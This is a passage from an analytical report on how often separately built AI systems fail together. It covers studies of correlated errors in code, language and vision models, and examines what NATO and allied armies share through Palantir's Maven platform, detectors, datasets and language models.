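In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve language models solve 224 programming problems. Voting among three or five solutions achieved 43% or 44% of the reliability gain expected if solutions failed independently. When all the solutions came from one model, the figure was below 30%. This is a hint that sharing a model makes failures overlap more than the problems alone would, though the study tested code, not images. They also analysed ordinary tests and edge cases separately, because the standard calculation assumes that all tests are equally likely to cause a failure.

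All these experiments concern programs that rarely fail. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot establish independence for software that must almost never fail. Vehicle detectors fail often enough that a few thousand images would give a usable joint failure rate for common scenes. But for a rare scene, such as a farm truck loaded with irrigation pipes, there may be too few images to measure that rate.

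### The dispute over the baseline

Comparing joint failures with the rate expected if systems failed independently attributes all of the excess overlap to the systems, including the part caused by difficult inputs. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, studied commercial systems for tasks such as recognising facial expressions, and found more joint failure than independence predicts on all eleven of their datasets. They chose not to correct for difficulty because "'hardness' is observer-relative". An input that is hard for one class of models may be easy for another, or for a person. They could easily label sampled face images that every system got wrong. In targeting, a measure that corrected for the difficulty of fog would treat a weakness of cameras, which radar does not share, as a property of the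 scene.

The strongest evidence for the opposite position comes from language models, where researchers have answers from hundreds of systems to the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from Hugging Face's public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another, HELM. For each pair of models, it measured how often their answers matched on questions both got wrong. On HELM, the answers matched 60% of the time, against 33% if models picked wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face data, they matched 42.3% of the time, against 12.7% at random.

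On the Hugging Face questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company (by 6.6 percentage points) or had the same architecture (by 7.6 points). More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. These figures cover only the questions both models got wrong, so they don't measure how often models fail together. Two models that are both wrong on only 1% of questions, but always choose the same wrong answer, would score 100%.

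Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. Models in the more accurate bands made more similar mistakes. To check whether difficulty explained this, they grouped the questions by how many models answered them correctly. Similarity was about the same in every group, though slightly higher for the hardest questions, and they concluded that difficulty was not a significant confounder.

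Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the same kind of data and disagreed. Garg and Raghavan have a stake in the earlier work, since Garg co-authored the Kim paper and Raghavan helped to define algorithmic monoculture. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. In their version, the probability of a correct response is Φ(s × ability + d), where s is how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones, d is how easy it is, and Φ is a function that turns any number into a probability. They subtracted this prediction from each actual response and measured whether the differences were still correlated across models.

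The first experiment covered 72 models on the 14,042 HELM questions and 451 models on 11,994 Hugging Face questions. Assuming that every question was equally difficult produced strong correlations between models, slightly higher than those from the earlier methods. Letting difficulty vary shrank the correlations substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. On this baseline, many models had seemed similar only because the same questions were hard for them.

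The disagreement with Goel and colleagues probably comes partly from what counts as difficulty. Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty separately for every answer option, so they treated a wrong option that most models choose as a property of the question. Goel and colleagues counted the same shared error as similarity between models. The choice is partly a matter of definition. If most detectors mistake irrigation pipes on a truck for launch tubes, one can call the truck a difficult input or say that the detectors have a common blind spot, and the joint failure rate is the same either way.

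Their second experiment shows that correcting for difficulty can hide correlation between models. They repeated the analysis using only the OpenAI models in the HELM data, which probably share training data and design. The correlations among these models fell to the level of noise, then reappeared as models from other companies were added. The same thing happened with 57 models that Jo and colleagues trained themselves to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty of these were random forests (collections of decision trees), which did not seem correlated when analysed alone but did when the other kinds of model were included.

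This happens because nobody knows the true difficulty of a question. The method infers it from how the models do, so when all the models fail a question together, it rates the question as very hard. For example, if the only detectors in a study are two identical launcher detectors that miss the same 100 of 1,000 launchers, one can assign a difficulty of 1 to those 100 launchers and 0 to the rest. Eckhardt and Lee's formula then gives a joint failure rate of 10% without assuming that the detectors share anything. The data therefore can't distinguish complete monoculture from completely independent detectors tested on inputs of very uneven difficulty. Jo and colleagues proved more generally that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

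On the HELM data, Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the models were independent or just too similar for the method to work. On the more varied Hugging Face data, a richer analysis found two clusters of models, which roughly matched developers and model families rather than different strengths, such as mathematics or reading. Jo and colleagues took this as evidence of some monoculture. They recommend choosing a baseline on theoretical grounds, using a diverse set of models, and checking whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable baselines.

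### Choosing a baseline for targeting

The right baseline depends on the question. An officer who wants to know whether army B's detector would catch an error by army A's needs the joint failure rate. Dividing it by A's miss rate gives the chance that B also misses a launcher that A has missed, which is 10% if the errors are independent, 55% when κ is 0.5 and 68% in the tarpaulin example. The cause of the overlap doesn't matter for this question. Correcting for difficulty would remove the measured overlap in the tarpaulin example, but both armies would still miss the same 68 launchers.

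An official deciding whether to pay for a different backbone needs to know whether sharing caused the overlap. The right comparison is with two detectors that are as accurate as A and B but have nothing in common, run on the same images. Suppose A and B share a backbone, each misses 10% of the launchers, and both miss the same 8%. If an unrelated pair with the same individual miss rates jointly misses 6.8%, sharing accounts for 1.2 percentage points. Comparing A and B with statistically independent detectors, which would jointly miss only 1%, would make sharing seem to account for 7 points. The official might then expect a new backbone to cut joint misses to 1%, when it would cut them only to 6.8%.

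Such a pair may be hard to find, because most of the public detectors that Liezenga and colleagues tested started from MS COCO. If the comparison detectors also started from COCO, any blind spot from COCO would count as input difficulty, and sharing would seem to have little effect. The OpenAI models had the same problem. Researchers could train comparison detectors from scratch, but with so few labelled military images these would probably be less accurate. Less accurate detectors miss more launchers together even if they share nothing, so this would also make the shared backbone look less harmful than it is.

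## What armed forces share: vendors, datasets and pretrained models

Finding two detectors with nothing in common requires knowing what fielded detectors are made of, but armed forces publish far more about contracts than about models. A contract announcement usually gives the vendor and price but seldom identifies the detector, let alone its backbone or training images. The evidence of sharing is therefore strongest for platforms and weakest for backbones, although the worry about common blind spots is mainly about detectors and the models and data used to build them.

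The table separates documented sharing from sharing that one can only infer, and from points that remain open.

| Layer | Example | Who uses it | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Palantir's Maven Smart System | All US combatant commands, NATO headquarters, Ukraine; Poland has signed a contract | Documented |
| Language model | Anthropic's Claude inside Maven | US forces, including in the 2026 war with Iran | Documented; replacement under way |
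| Trained detector | Vision models from the Pentagon's mapping agency | US forces, through several platforms | Documented within US forces; open for NATO and Poland |
| Labels | One contract worth up to $708 million | Several US programmes | Contract documented; effect on fielded detectors inferred |
| Images | A store of 1.4 million satellite images | US agencies, companies and universities | Access documented; use in fielded detectors inferred |
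| Backbone | Public models pretrained on internet photographs | Researchers testing detectors for military use | Documented in research; inferred for fielded systems |
| Onboard chip | Nvidia's Jetson | Russian and Ukrainian drones, a Swedish test drone | Documented |

### One platform in many headquarters

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes Project Maven from the Maven Smart System. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme whose software detected the vehicle in the 2019 Syrian raid, covers many AI projects, including target recognition. The Maven Smart System is a platform that came out of the programme, and Palantir, an American data company, is its main builder. The platform puts drone video, satellite images, radar data and intelligence reports on one map, with a yellow box around each possible target that a vision model has found. On the same screen,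 a user can choose a target, compare the weapons that could reach it and order the strike.

In May 2024 the US Army awarded Palantir $480 million over five years to expand the Project Maven platform from a prototype with few operators to a system with thousands of users at five combatant commands. Combatant commands are the headquarters that direct American operations in a region or a field such as transport, and *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) lists the five. By March 2026 every combatant command used the platform, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). That month Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that it become a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the budget.

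CSIS estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users, extrapolating from a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September 2026 that Maven had already replaced "six, eight, ten" other data-analysis systems (Defense One, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, 2026). Each replacement may remove a tool with different thresholds or different rules for merging reports, although some of the old tools may have drawn on the same feeds.

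NATO agreed to buy its own version of Maven from Palantir without a competition, and the procurement took six months (Rozouvan, *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*). A representative of NATO's military headquarters said at the time that nine member nations already used Maven. NATO's procurement agency completed the purchase on 25 March 2025 (NCIA, *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system*, 2025). By March 2026 the software was running at the alliance's military headquarters in Belgium and a second headquarters in the Netherlands, and an admiral told Janes (2026) that all the operational headquarters would receive it. It reached what the alliance calls full technical operational capability on 22 June (NATO Joint Warfare Centre, *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability*, 2026). An officer from any member state may therefore work with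 Maven at a NATO headquarters, whatever software that officer's own army has.

Poland signed a five-year contract worth about $300 million for Palantir's Maven software on 27 November 2026. The Polish version will be called Saturn, according to Jones (2026) in *Poland strikes deal with US tech firm for military AI tool*. The defence ministry expects to use it for logistics, cyberdefence, training, reconnaissance and command, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *Ministry of Defense happy with purchase of AI from Palantir* (2026). In a statement quoted by Weeks (2026) in *Poland Purchases Palantir’s Maven Software*, an article for a campaigning anti-war site, the ministry promises that the software will run on the military's closed infrastructure and that Palantir will have no access to the data or encryption keys and no remote access to the system.

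NATO made a similar choice. The director of its Maven task force, quoted by Rozouvan (2026) in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, says that NATO's version belongs to the alliance and holds NATO data on NATO servers. Such arrangements protect secrets, but they could slow the discovery of a common error. If Polish analysts found that a detector in Saturn mistook irrigation pipes for launch tubes, Palantir's other customers would learn of it only if Poland told them.

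Judging by Stanley's remarks, American cooperation with Britain looks looser. Stanley said the Pentagon was working with its Five Eyes partners (the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and some NATO and Asian allies to understand their needs and help them avoid mistakes it had already made. Such advice could lead allies to make similar purchases, but it is not itself a shared system.

Other European governments are looking for a platform of their own, according to a November 2026 Reuters story published in The Jerusalem Post as *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*. France is developing a platform called Arcadia with several suppliers and plans to have a version ready for the field by mid-2027. Germany wants to deploy a platform from 2027, and Palantir is not on its shortlist. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the candidates would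 not match Palantir's software but should achieve about 80% of what Germany needs within a year. The Netherlands uses some Palantir software and wants a European alternative within two years, probably from a combination of suppliers. Helsing, a German defence company, had just unveiled a competing product, Clarity. Reuters also reported that Ukraine has used Maven widely.

The French intelligence service has reportedly gone further and recently stopped using Palantir, while the Netherlands was still evaluating Maven, according to Kort.news' *NAVO omarmt omstreden AI-systeem van Palantir* (2026), a machine-written summary of a report by the Dutch broadcaster NOS. This second-hand evidence is weaker than that for the Arcadia plan, which a named French procurement official described to Reuters.

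These governments mainly worry about depending on an American supplier. Any variety in errors would be a by-product, and it might be small. If Arcadia and NATO's Maven both displayed detections from the same French company, armies on the two rival platforms would still share a detector.

### Whose detectors run in Maven

A platform receives each detection as data, with a location, a label, a score and perhaps a picture. It can display detections from any detector that delivers them in the right format, so two armies may use the same platform without sharing any detector.

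American documents support this distinction. According to CSIS, the Pentagon divided responsibility for Maven in 2022. Its AI office paid for the platform's licences and managed the text functions. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses maps and imagery for the armed forces, took on the image work, including the production of vision models. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* dates the agency's role from January 2023. The vision work also became a program of record well before the platform did. *Maintaining Decision Advantage on the Battlefield*, by the contractor ECS, reproduces 2025 remarks in which NGA's director described how the agency's models had improved in the year since then. Feinberg's memo of March 2026 moved oversight of the platform entirely to the AI office, but CSIS mentions no such transfer for the production of vision models.

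The models came from a changing group of companies. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) draws on interviews by a Georgetown University team with soldiers, officials and contractors who had developed the platform with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. At least 21 companies took part. ECS, the integrator, found suppliers, brought them in and sometimes dropped them. Its suppliers included large firms such as Microsoft and the satellite company Maxar, and small AI firms such as Clarifai and CrowdAI. Palantir became the main supplier of the interface and workflow software. At various times the programme gave several vendors of vision algorithms the same task to test different approaches. In an April 2026 brochure, the contractor, now Everforth ECS, still advertised target detection in optical images, radar images and video as part of its Maven work (Everforth ECS, 2026).

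The corps' version of the platform let users choose which algorithms to apply, and operators switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling. Two American units could therefore have used the same platform on the same day with different detectors, or every unit could have settled on the same one. Probasco's account is consistent with both possibilities, so it does not show how varied Maven's detectors were at any given moment.

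Detectors also reach users who don't have the platform. NGA says that Maven's detections feed several other platforms, and that it has become better at sharing data, models and detections with partners for use in their existing tools. It also aims to deliver vision models to the military services for use on autonomous systems. If it does, an American drone and an American headquarters could run versions of the same detector even though only the headquarters has Palantir's software. A survey of Palantir contracts would miss this sharing.

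NGA's description is the best evidence that separate military users run the same detector, but the users it identifies most clearly are parts of the American forces. It also mentions "partners", which could include foreign ones. Another document, such as an agreement to transfer a model, would be needed to show that an allied army runs NGA's detector.

NATO's version of Maven seems to have at least one detector from elsewhere. ThreatCluster, an automated news digest, cites a Palantir blog post in reporting that NATO's Maven has integrated satellite-image detection algorithms from Safran.AI, a French company, since late 2025. The digest is a weak source, but CSIS, drawing on another Palantir post from March 2026, describes the same mechanism, in which an outside AI system produced the detections and the platform took them in. Palantir's head of defence growth had already said in 2024 that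 the company would build AI from other firms into Maven under its new contract, along with any new AI tool that the government bought and wanted there.

Suppose both armies in the farm-truck example have Maven, but army A's boxes come from NGA's detector and army B's from Safran.AI's. The truck with the irrigation pipes appears on both maps as a rocket launcher, with the same symbol and perhaps a similar score. The officer at the joint headquarters would have some reason to count two reports, since different companies produced the detectors. If both armies ran NGA's detector on similar images, the screen could look the same, but the second report would add very little. The officer could not tell these cases apart from the display unless it also recorded which model produced each box.

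The Polish ministry's statement, as Weeks quotes it, describes where the software will run and who will hold the keys but does not identify a detector, so Saturn could use American models, a European company's or Poland's own. If Poland adapted a model to its own data on its closed system, that version would gradually diverge from everyone else's, even if it started as the same file.

### What the language models do

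Maven also contains large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which are separate from its detectors. Palantir connects them to the platform through its Artificial Intelligence Platform. CSIS, which reviewed unpublished Palantir documentation, describes tools that let users question the system in ordinary language, analyse documents and build small functions without writing code. Another tool uses a language model to search the rules on what intelligence may go to foreign partners. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at NGA, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections from vision models. He also said they can help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions and develop courses of action.

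The language model therefore usually works on a detector's output. If the detector has labelled the farm truck a launcher, a language model that receives only the label has no information about the pipes. It could compound the mistake by describing three such trucks parked in a row as a rocket battery preparing to fire. Two armies with unrelated detectors but the same language model could then reach similar wrong conclusions from different detector errors. This is an inference from how the parts connect, and none of these accounts documents a case.

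After Palantir announced a partnership with Anthropic in November 2024, this layer was a monoculture. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks, and its model Claude powered Maven's language functions. "We were single-threaded on one vendor," Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said, according to CSIS. A dispute over contract terms ended the arrangement in 2026. Anthropic refused to permit "any lawful use" of Claude or to drop restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude within six months. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply models for classified networks, and DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon was poised to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October.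 Michael promised that the department would never again depend on a single model.

NATO's version already had more choice. The alliance says it supports any AI model, such as those of the French company Mistral and the American company Meta. Both companies are best known in this context for language models, and the announcement does not mention detection.

Accounts differ on how much the language models contributed to targeting in Iran. Weeks quotes a commentary saying that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets in the first day. CSIS attributes the strikes on those targets to Maven as a whole, and its description of the language tools leaves detection to the vision models. An unnamed NGA official told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models made it five times faster again. Even on that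 estimate, replacing Claude with another company's model would not change what the vision models detect.

Khlaaf and colleagues warned about commercial foundation models in targeting in 2024, before most of this came to light. Much of their evidence came from proposals and advertising. One company suggested that images from DALL-E, a commercial image generator, could help Pentagon computers to recognise battlefield conditions. Primer advertised software that would write targeting reports from public information, and Scale AI pitched an "AI ammo-factory" to US Special Operations Command. Khlaaf and colleagues also noted that Gospel and Lavender, the Israeli targeting systems whose use in Gaza has drawn the most criticism, are not foundation models, but cited them as a precedent for the harm that error-prone predictions can do.

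The warning has since proved correct for language models, which now run inside a major targeting platform, but it is still closer to a forecast for the vision models that find vehicles. Stanley said in September 2026 that the Pentagon would adopt commercial AI models, customise them with its own data and build its own where necessary. This is close to what Khlaaf and colleagues expected, but Stanley was describing a general policy rather than a detector.

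The DALL-E proposal would create a form of sharing that is hard to trace. Two armies that never exchanged a file could train their detectors on artificial pictures of launchers from the same generator, and both detectors would learn how it depicts launchers, including any errors. Khlaaf and colleagues concluded that it may be necessary to insulate military AI from commercial foundation models. Their reasons were security and the personal data in such models, but insulation would also remove this common source of errors. It would be a setback for armies with few labelled images of their own, since they gain most from a pretrained model.

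### Images, labels and pretrained models

The best-documented shared image collection is American. NGA (2025) describes an unclassified "data lake" with 1.4 million licensed images from commercial satellite companies such as Planet, which photographs the ground, and ICEYE, which uses radar. More than 200 engineers, data scientists and other users from government, industry and universities can train and deploy models on it. Two companies competing for different contracts could therefore build their detectors from the same images. NGA's description shows that these users have access to the data lake, but it is an inference that any detector now in the field was built with it.

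Labels matter more than raw images, and a single supplier of them may affect several programmes. In September 2024 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) invited bids for a contract called Sequoia, worth up to $708 million over up to seven years. The winner would label data for NGA, other agencies that work with such imagery, and the Defense Department. The announcement, NGA (2024), lists Maven's vision algorithms among the uses. A news report reproduced on NGA's website put worldwide spending on data labelling in 2022 at about $800 million. The contract went to a start-up, Enabled Intelligence, according to Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract*.

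Enabled Intelligence is also Maxar's partner in a separate NGA project to detect aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars in satellite images (*NGA taps Maxar commercial tech for AI-driven object detection*, Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2025). The same small company therefore works on two detection efforts that look separate on a list of prime contractors. Its role in Maxar's project may be to check models rather than label images, and NGA presumably writes the labelling rules for both projects. If those rules classify ambiguous flatbeds as launchers, a second labelling company following them would do the same.

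Ukraine's defence ministry holds the other military dataset that could feed many systems, because Ukrainian authorities can let companies train on selections from it. Its footage from the front is valuable because nobody else has it. Models that allied companies train on this footage would also learn from its particular mix of vehicles, seasons and camera angles. It is unclear how many fielded systems have been trained on it.

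Public datasets are available to everyone, and some came from the American military. Its research agencies sponsored MSTAR, a 1990s set of radar images of military vehicles, and in 2018 NGA helped to release xView, which has about a million labelled objects in satellite photographs. Researchers led from Wuhan University published DOTA, a widely used collection of aerial images. Developers can also download complete detectors, such as those of the YOLO family, already trained on MS COCO. Two developers could therefore have started from the same data or weights, and research papers show that some do, but establishing what a particular weapon contains takes more evidence.

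Military research offers firmer evidence about the models developers start from. Both the TNO team and Liezenga and colleagues began with public pretrained models. Liezenga and colleagues also added drone footage from Chinese cities, an example of how public data crosses political lines more easily than equipment does. These were experiments, and a ministry buying a weapon could require something else. But the practical reason for starting from a public model is that labelled military images are scarce, and that shortage affects small defence companies at least as much as laboratories.

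### How separate the supply chains are

Several facts count against at least the strong form of the sharing premise. The largest buyer does not rely on public data alone. NGA reports that its Maven work has generated millions of labels, and it posted the full terms of the Sequoia contract only on a classified website. A detector trained on that many military examples might keep little of what it first learned from COCO, though this would need measuring. Foreign and commercial developers could not easily have trained on the same secret images. Secrecy also limits the evidence, because allies' classified training sets could overlap without any public trace.

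The United States also spreads its procurement money more widely than Maven's prominence suggests. In September 2024, NGA chose ten vendors, including Airbus's American arm, Maxar and the satellite company BlackSky, for a $290 million programme of commercial computer vision and analysis (NGA, 2024). Ten vendors can have ten different detectors, but they can also share a backbone or a labelling partner, as Maxar's link with Enabled Intelligence illustrates. The number of vendors is therefore only an upper limit on variety.

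Customisation also makes systems differ. The 18th Airborne Corps worked with its developers in 90-day cycles. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm did worse after the weather changed, the developers revised it to cope with different conditions. Two forces that start with the same detector and revise it separately on this schedule will soon have different detectors, although they may still share a backbone. A central supplier that sends every force the same revision makes their systems more alike.

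The clearest separation is between China and the United States. Army Recognition's *How civilian tech is powering China's army to rival the US* summarises a study of Chinese military AI contracts by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The article reports that state-owned conglomerates such as the electronics group CETC and the arms maker NORINCO still dominate by value, while newer commercial suppliers won 764 of the contracts. On this evidence, an American and a Chinese targeting system are unlikely to come from the same vendor or run on the same platform.

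The evidence on vendors does not show whether armed forces share backbones. According to the same article, Chinese policy is to turn civilian technology into military equipment at short notice. A company doing that with image recognition could begin with a public model, as European researchers did. Its detector would come from a Chinese vendor and be trained on Chinese military data, but it might start from the same pretrained weights as a detector in a NATO army. Contract records would show no link between the two systems. The documented common component in Russian and Ukrainian drones is an Nvidia chip, which does not determine which detector either side uses.

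## Errors that separately trained vision models have in common

Contract records can show that two detectors came from different companies, but not that they make different mistakes. Even if each army's supplier trained its own model from scratch, Eckhardt and Lee's argument implies that the detectors would fail together more often than if their errors were independent, because some inputs are hard for almost any system. The argument does not establish how much more often.

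Studies of image classifiers, commercial face-analysis services and models that answer questions about pictures usually find that different models make many of the same errors. When the best of three face-analysis services was wrong, the other two were both wrong 42% to 67% of the time, depending on the dataset. But most of the models had been trained on the same or similar images, and the test pictures mostly showed everyday objects and faces. None of the measurements comes from military images or fielded weapons.

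### Networks compared with people

Geirhos and colleagues, who introduced κ in 2020, tested sixteen publicly available image classifiers from the PyTorch library. Each network had its own training run, but all of them used ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories.

The networks and ten people sorted the same altered pictures into 16 categories, such as car, dog and chair. Some pictures were line drawings, some were black silhouettes, and some combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. On all three kinds, two networks' errors were typically more alike than two people's. The highest κ between networks was 0.793, for a pair with different wiring, one with 18 layers and the other 121. On the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, CORnet-S, a network modeled on the primate visual system, had a κ of 0.711 with an ordinary ResNet-50,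 while pairs of people averaged 0.331.

*VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) had six vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, trace paths through the same images three times each. κ between runs of a single model ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. The task is different, so the comparison with these values is rough, but two networks of different design can apparently overlap about as much as repeated runs of some single models.

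Networks and people hardly agreed. On the line drawings, people were right 87% of the time and the networks 23%, and κ between a network and a person was close to zero. On the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, κ between ResNet-50 and people was 0.068. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and networks very likely use different strategies. But κ was low partly because the accuracies were so different. On the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, people were right 78% of the time and ResNet-50 18%, so κ could not exceed about 0.12 even if the person were right on every picture that ResNet-50 got right. The measured value is more than half of that maximum, so this test is weaker evidence of different strategies than it first appears.

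Later studies found that more accurate models still make different errors from people. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested 58 models and 19 people on pictures with artificial distortions, such as a photograph rebuilt from small tiles of other photographs. The best models matched or beat the best people, but κ between people and models ranged only from 0 to 0.4. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) grouped distortions by how hard people found them, and people agreed with one another more than any model agreed with them. An analyst who looks at the picture of the farm truck may therefore catch an error that a second detector would repeat.

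People can share errors too. Toups and colleagues compared two dermatologists with two medical models on 656 photographs of skin lesions, using biopsy results as the correct answers. The dermatologists succeeded and failed on the same photographs even more consistently than the models did. Some of the lesions seem to have been hard for both people and models, unlike line drawings, which are easy for people but hard for networks.

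### Changing the design and changing the data

The sixteen networks had different designs but were trained on the same photographs. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) widened the comparison to 52 models and 17 kinds of altered picture. The models included transformers, a newer design, and some that had learned without labels. On sketches, most models made very similar errors whatever their design or training method. Some exceptions made errors more like people's and had learned from far more data, such as CLIP, which was trained on 400 million images.

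The same study also varied network design and training data separately. The table gives κ between an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and each of four other networks.

| Test pictures | VGG-16 (different design, same photographs) | ResNet-50 (same design, repainted photographs) | ViT-S (transformer, same photographs) | BagNet-9 (very restricted design, same photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
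| Sketches | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Painting styles | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| Line drawings | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Silhouettes | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| Conflicting shape and texture | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

The repainted photographs were ImageNet pictures whose textures had been replaced with the style of a painting. Two networks of the same design trained on different pictures agreed less than two networks of different designs trained on the same pictures, although the difference was small on silhouettes. Unequal accuracy probably exaggerates the effect in places, because it limits how high κ can be, and the network trained on repainted photographs should do much better on the painting-style test. But both training sets showed the same objects with the same labels, so networks from two companies that collected their own pictures might differ more than these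 two did.

In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) compared mainly models that classified 74% to 78% of ImageNet's test images correctly, to limit the effect of unequal accuracy. They paired a standard ResNet-50 with increasingly different models from a collection of 82 and counted the images that only one model in each pair got right. That count was lowest when the second model was the same architecture retrained from a new random start. It rose with different training settings, then with a different architecture, then with a different training objective, and was highest for models trained on other large datasets. The models that differed most in their errors tended to differ in both objective and data, so the results can't be attributed to data alone.

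ResNet-50 (76.5% accurate) and ALIGN (75.5%) were one of the most different pairs, and combining their predictions raised accuracy to 83.4%. Unless combining them often corrected pictures that both had got wrong, ALIGN must have been right on at least about three in ten of ResNet-50's errors. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also raised a model's accuracy from 82.9% to as much as 86.7% by combining it only with models that were at most 77.4% accurate. This suggests that an alliance could gain from a detector that is somewhat worse but different, provided that somebody combines the outputs, which does not happen automatically when two armies fly separately.

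Shared errors can nearly disappear when systems have neither training data nor inputs in common. *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (2024) describes experiments that gave two-way classifiers separate training data and separate features, meaning different measurements of each case. The error correlations were around 0.01, compared with 0.24 for identical errors by classifiers that are right 60% of the time. An army with a camera and an ally with a radar would be in this situation if their training data were also separate, though the experiments did not involve targeting systems.

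### Commercial systems that fail on the same faces

Laboratory networks may resemble one another because researchers download the same datasets and use the same training methods. Competing commercial products might be expected to differ more. Toups and colleagues tested this by auditing commercial services, three for each task, on eleven datasets. For facial expressions, services from Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ had to assign each face to one of seven emotions.

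| Dataset | Pictures | Error rate of the best service | All three wrong | Expected if independent | H | Share of the best service's errors on which both others were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFDB | 15,300 | 28.3% | 15.2% | 3.8% | 4.0 | 54% |
| AFNET | 287,400 | 27.7% | 17.8% | 3.2% | 5.6 | 64% |
| EXPW | 31,500 | 27.2% | 18.1% | 3.6% | 5.1 | 67% |
| FER+ | 6,400 | 15.6% | 6.6% | 1.6% | 4.1 | 42% |

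The last three columns follow from the published error rates. If the other two services had been wrong on every picture that the best one got wrong, H would have been between 7.5 and 9.8, so the observed overlap is roughly half to two-thirds of the maximum. The companies disclose too little for outsiders to know what the services had in common, so Toups and colleagues could not test their expectation that shared data or models explained part of the overlap.

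The audit covered three years, so it shows which errors the services corrected over time. When a service became more accurate, only about 10% of its newly correct answers were on cases that both competitors had failed, although these made up 27% of the cases it could have improved on. In one year, Amazon's service for classifying texts as positive or negative cut its error rate on one dataset by 2.5 percentage points. It correctly classified 78 texts that all three services had previously misclassified, but began to misclassify 78 others that both competitors already got wrong, so the number of texts that all three got wrong did not change.

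If detectors behave the same way, an army that buys a better version would mostly start finding launchers that its ally's detector already finds, and detection would improve last for the launchers that both miss. This is an extrapolation from results on faces, speech and text, and a supplier that deliberately collected pictures of launchers that both miss might do better.

Two models can also fail together more often on some kinds of images than their average overlap suggests. For the two medical models, the joint failure rate on the darkest skin was 8.2% higher than expected if their errors were independent, while on the lightest skin it was 1.5% lower. The dermatologists showed no significant difference of this kind. Similarly, two vehicle detectors could look fairly independent on a whole test set and still fail together on flatbed trucks.

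### Seventeen newer models, fewer than three votes

*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested seventeen vision-language models from eight families on more than 37,000 questions about pictures. On the largest question set, VQAv2, with about 20,000 questions, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. The figure within families partly reflects shared weights, because some models were adapted from the same original, such as three built on the same small Qwen2.5-VL model. The figure across families is therefore the better guide to separately developed models.

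If the two armies' launcher detectors each miss 10% of launchers and their errors have a correlation of 0.53, they would both miss about 5.8% of launchers. Army B's detector would then miss about 58% of the launchers that army A's missed, compared with 10% if the errors were independent. At a correlation of 0.67, it would miss about 70% of them. Nobody has shown that vehicle detectors' errors are this correlated, but if they are, using a different developer might provide little protection.

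Bugaud also estimated that the seventeen models contained as much variety as 2.86 independent ones, so voting helped very little. The best single model scored 86.29% on VQAv2, and a vote that gave more weight to accurate models scored 86.70%. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right but the majority outvoted it. Always picking the right model for each question would have scored 95.06%, so the models did differ in which questions they answered correctly, but voting rarely made use of those differences.

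### Hard pictures or shared shortcuts

Models that share no weights may fail on the same picture because the picture is unclear or has the wrong label, or because they learned the same shortcut, a cue that goes with the right answer in the training pictures but not elsewhere. New training data can remove a shortcut, but if the picture lacks the necessary information, only a better picture or another sensor will help.

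Wrong labels are the simplest cause of shared errors. The 2021 study by Geirhos and colleagues cites an estimate that about 6% of ImageNet labels are plainly wrong. Two perfect models would both be marked wrong on that 6% of pictures, which gives a κ of 1 and an H of about 17. As models improve, bad labels make up more of the errors that remain. This may be one reason why Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found that more accurate language models make more similar mistakes. But wrong labels cannot explain the shared errors on the line drawings, which people got right 87% of the time.

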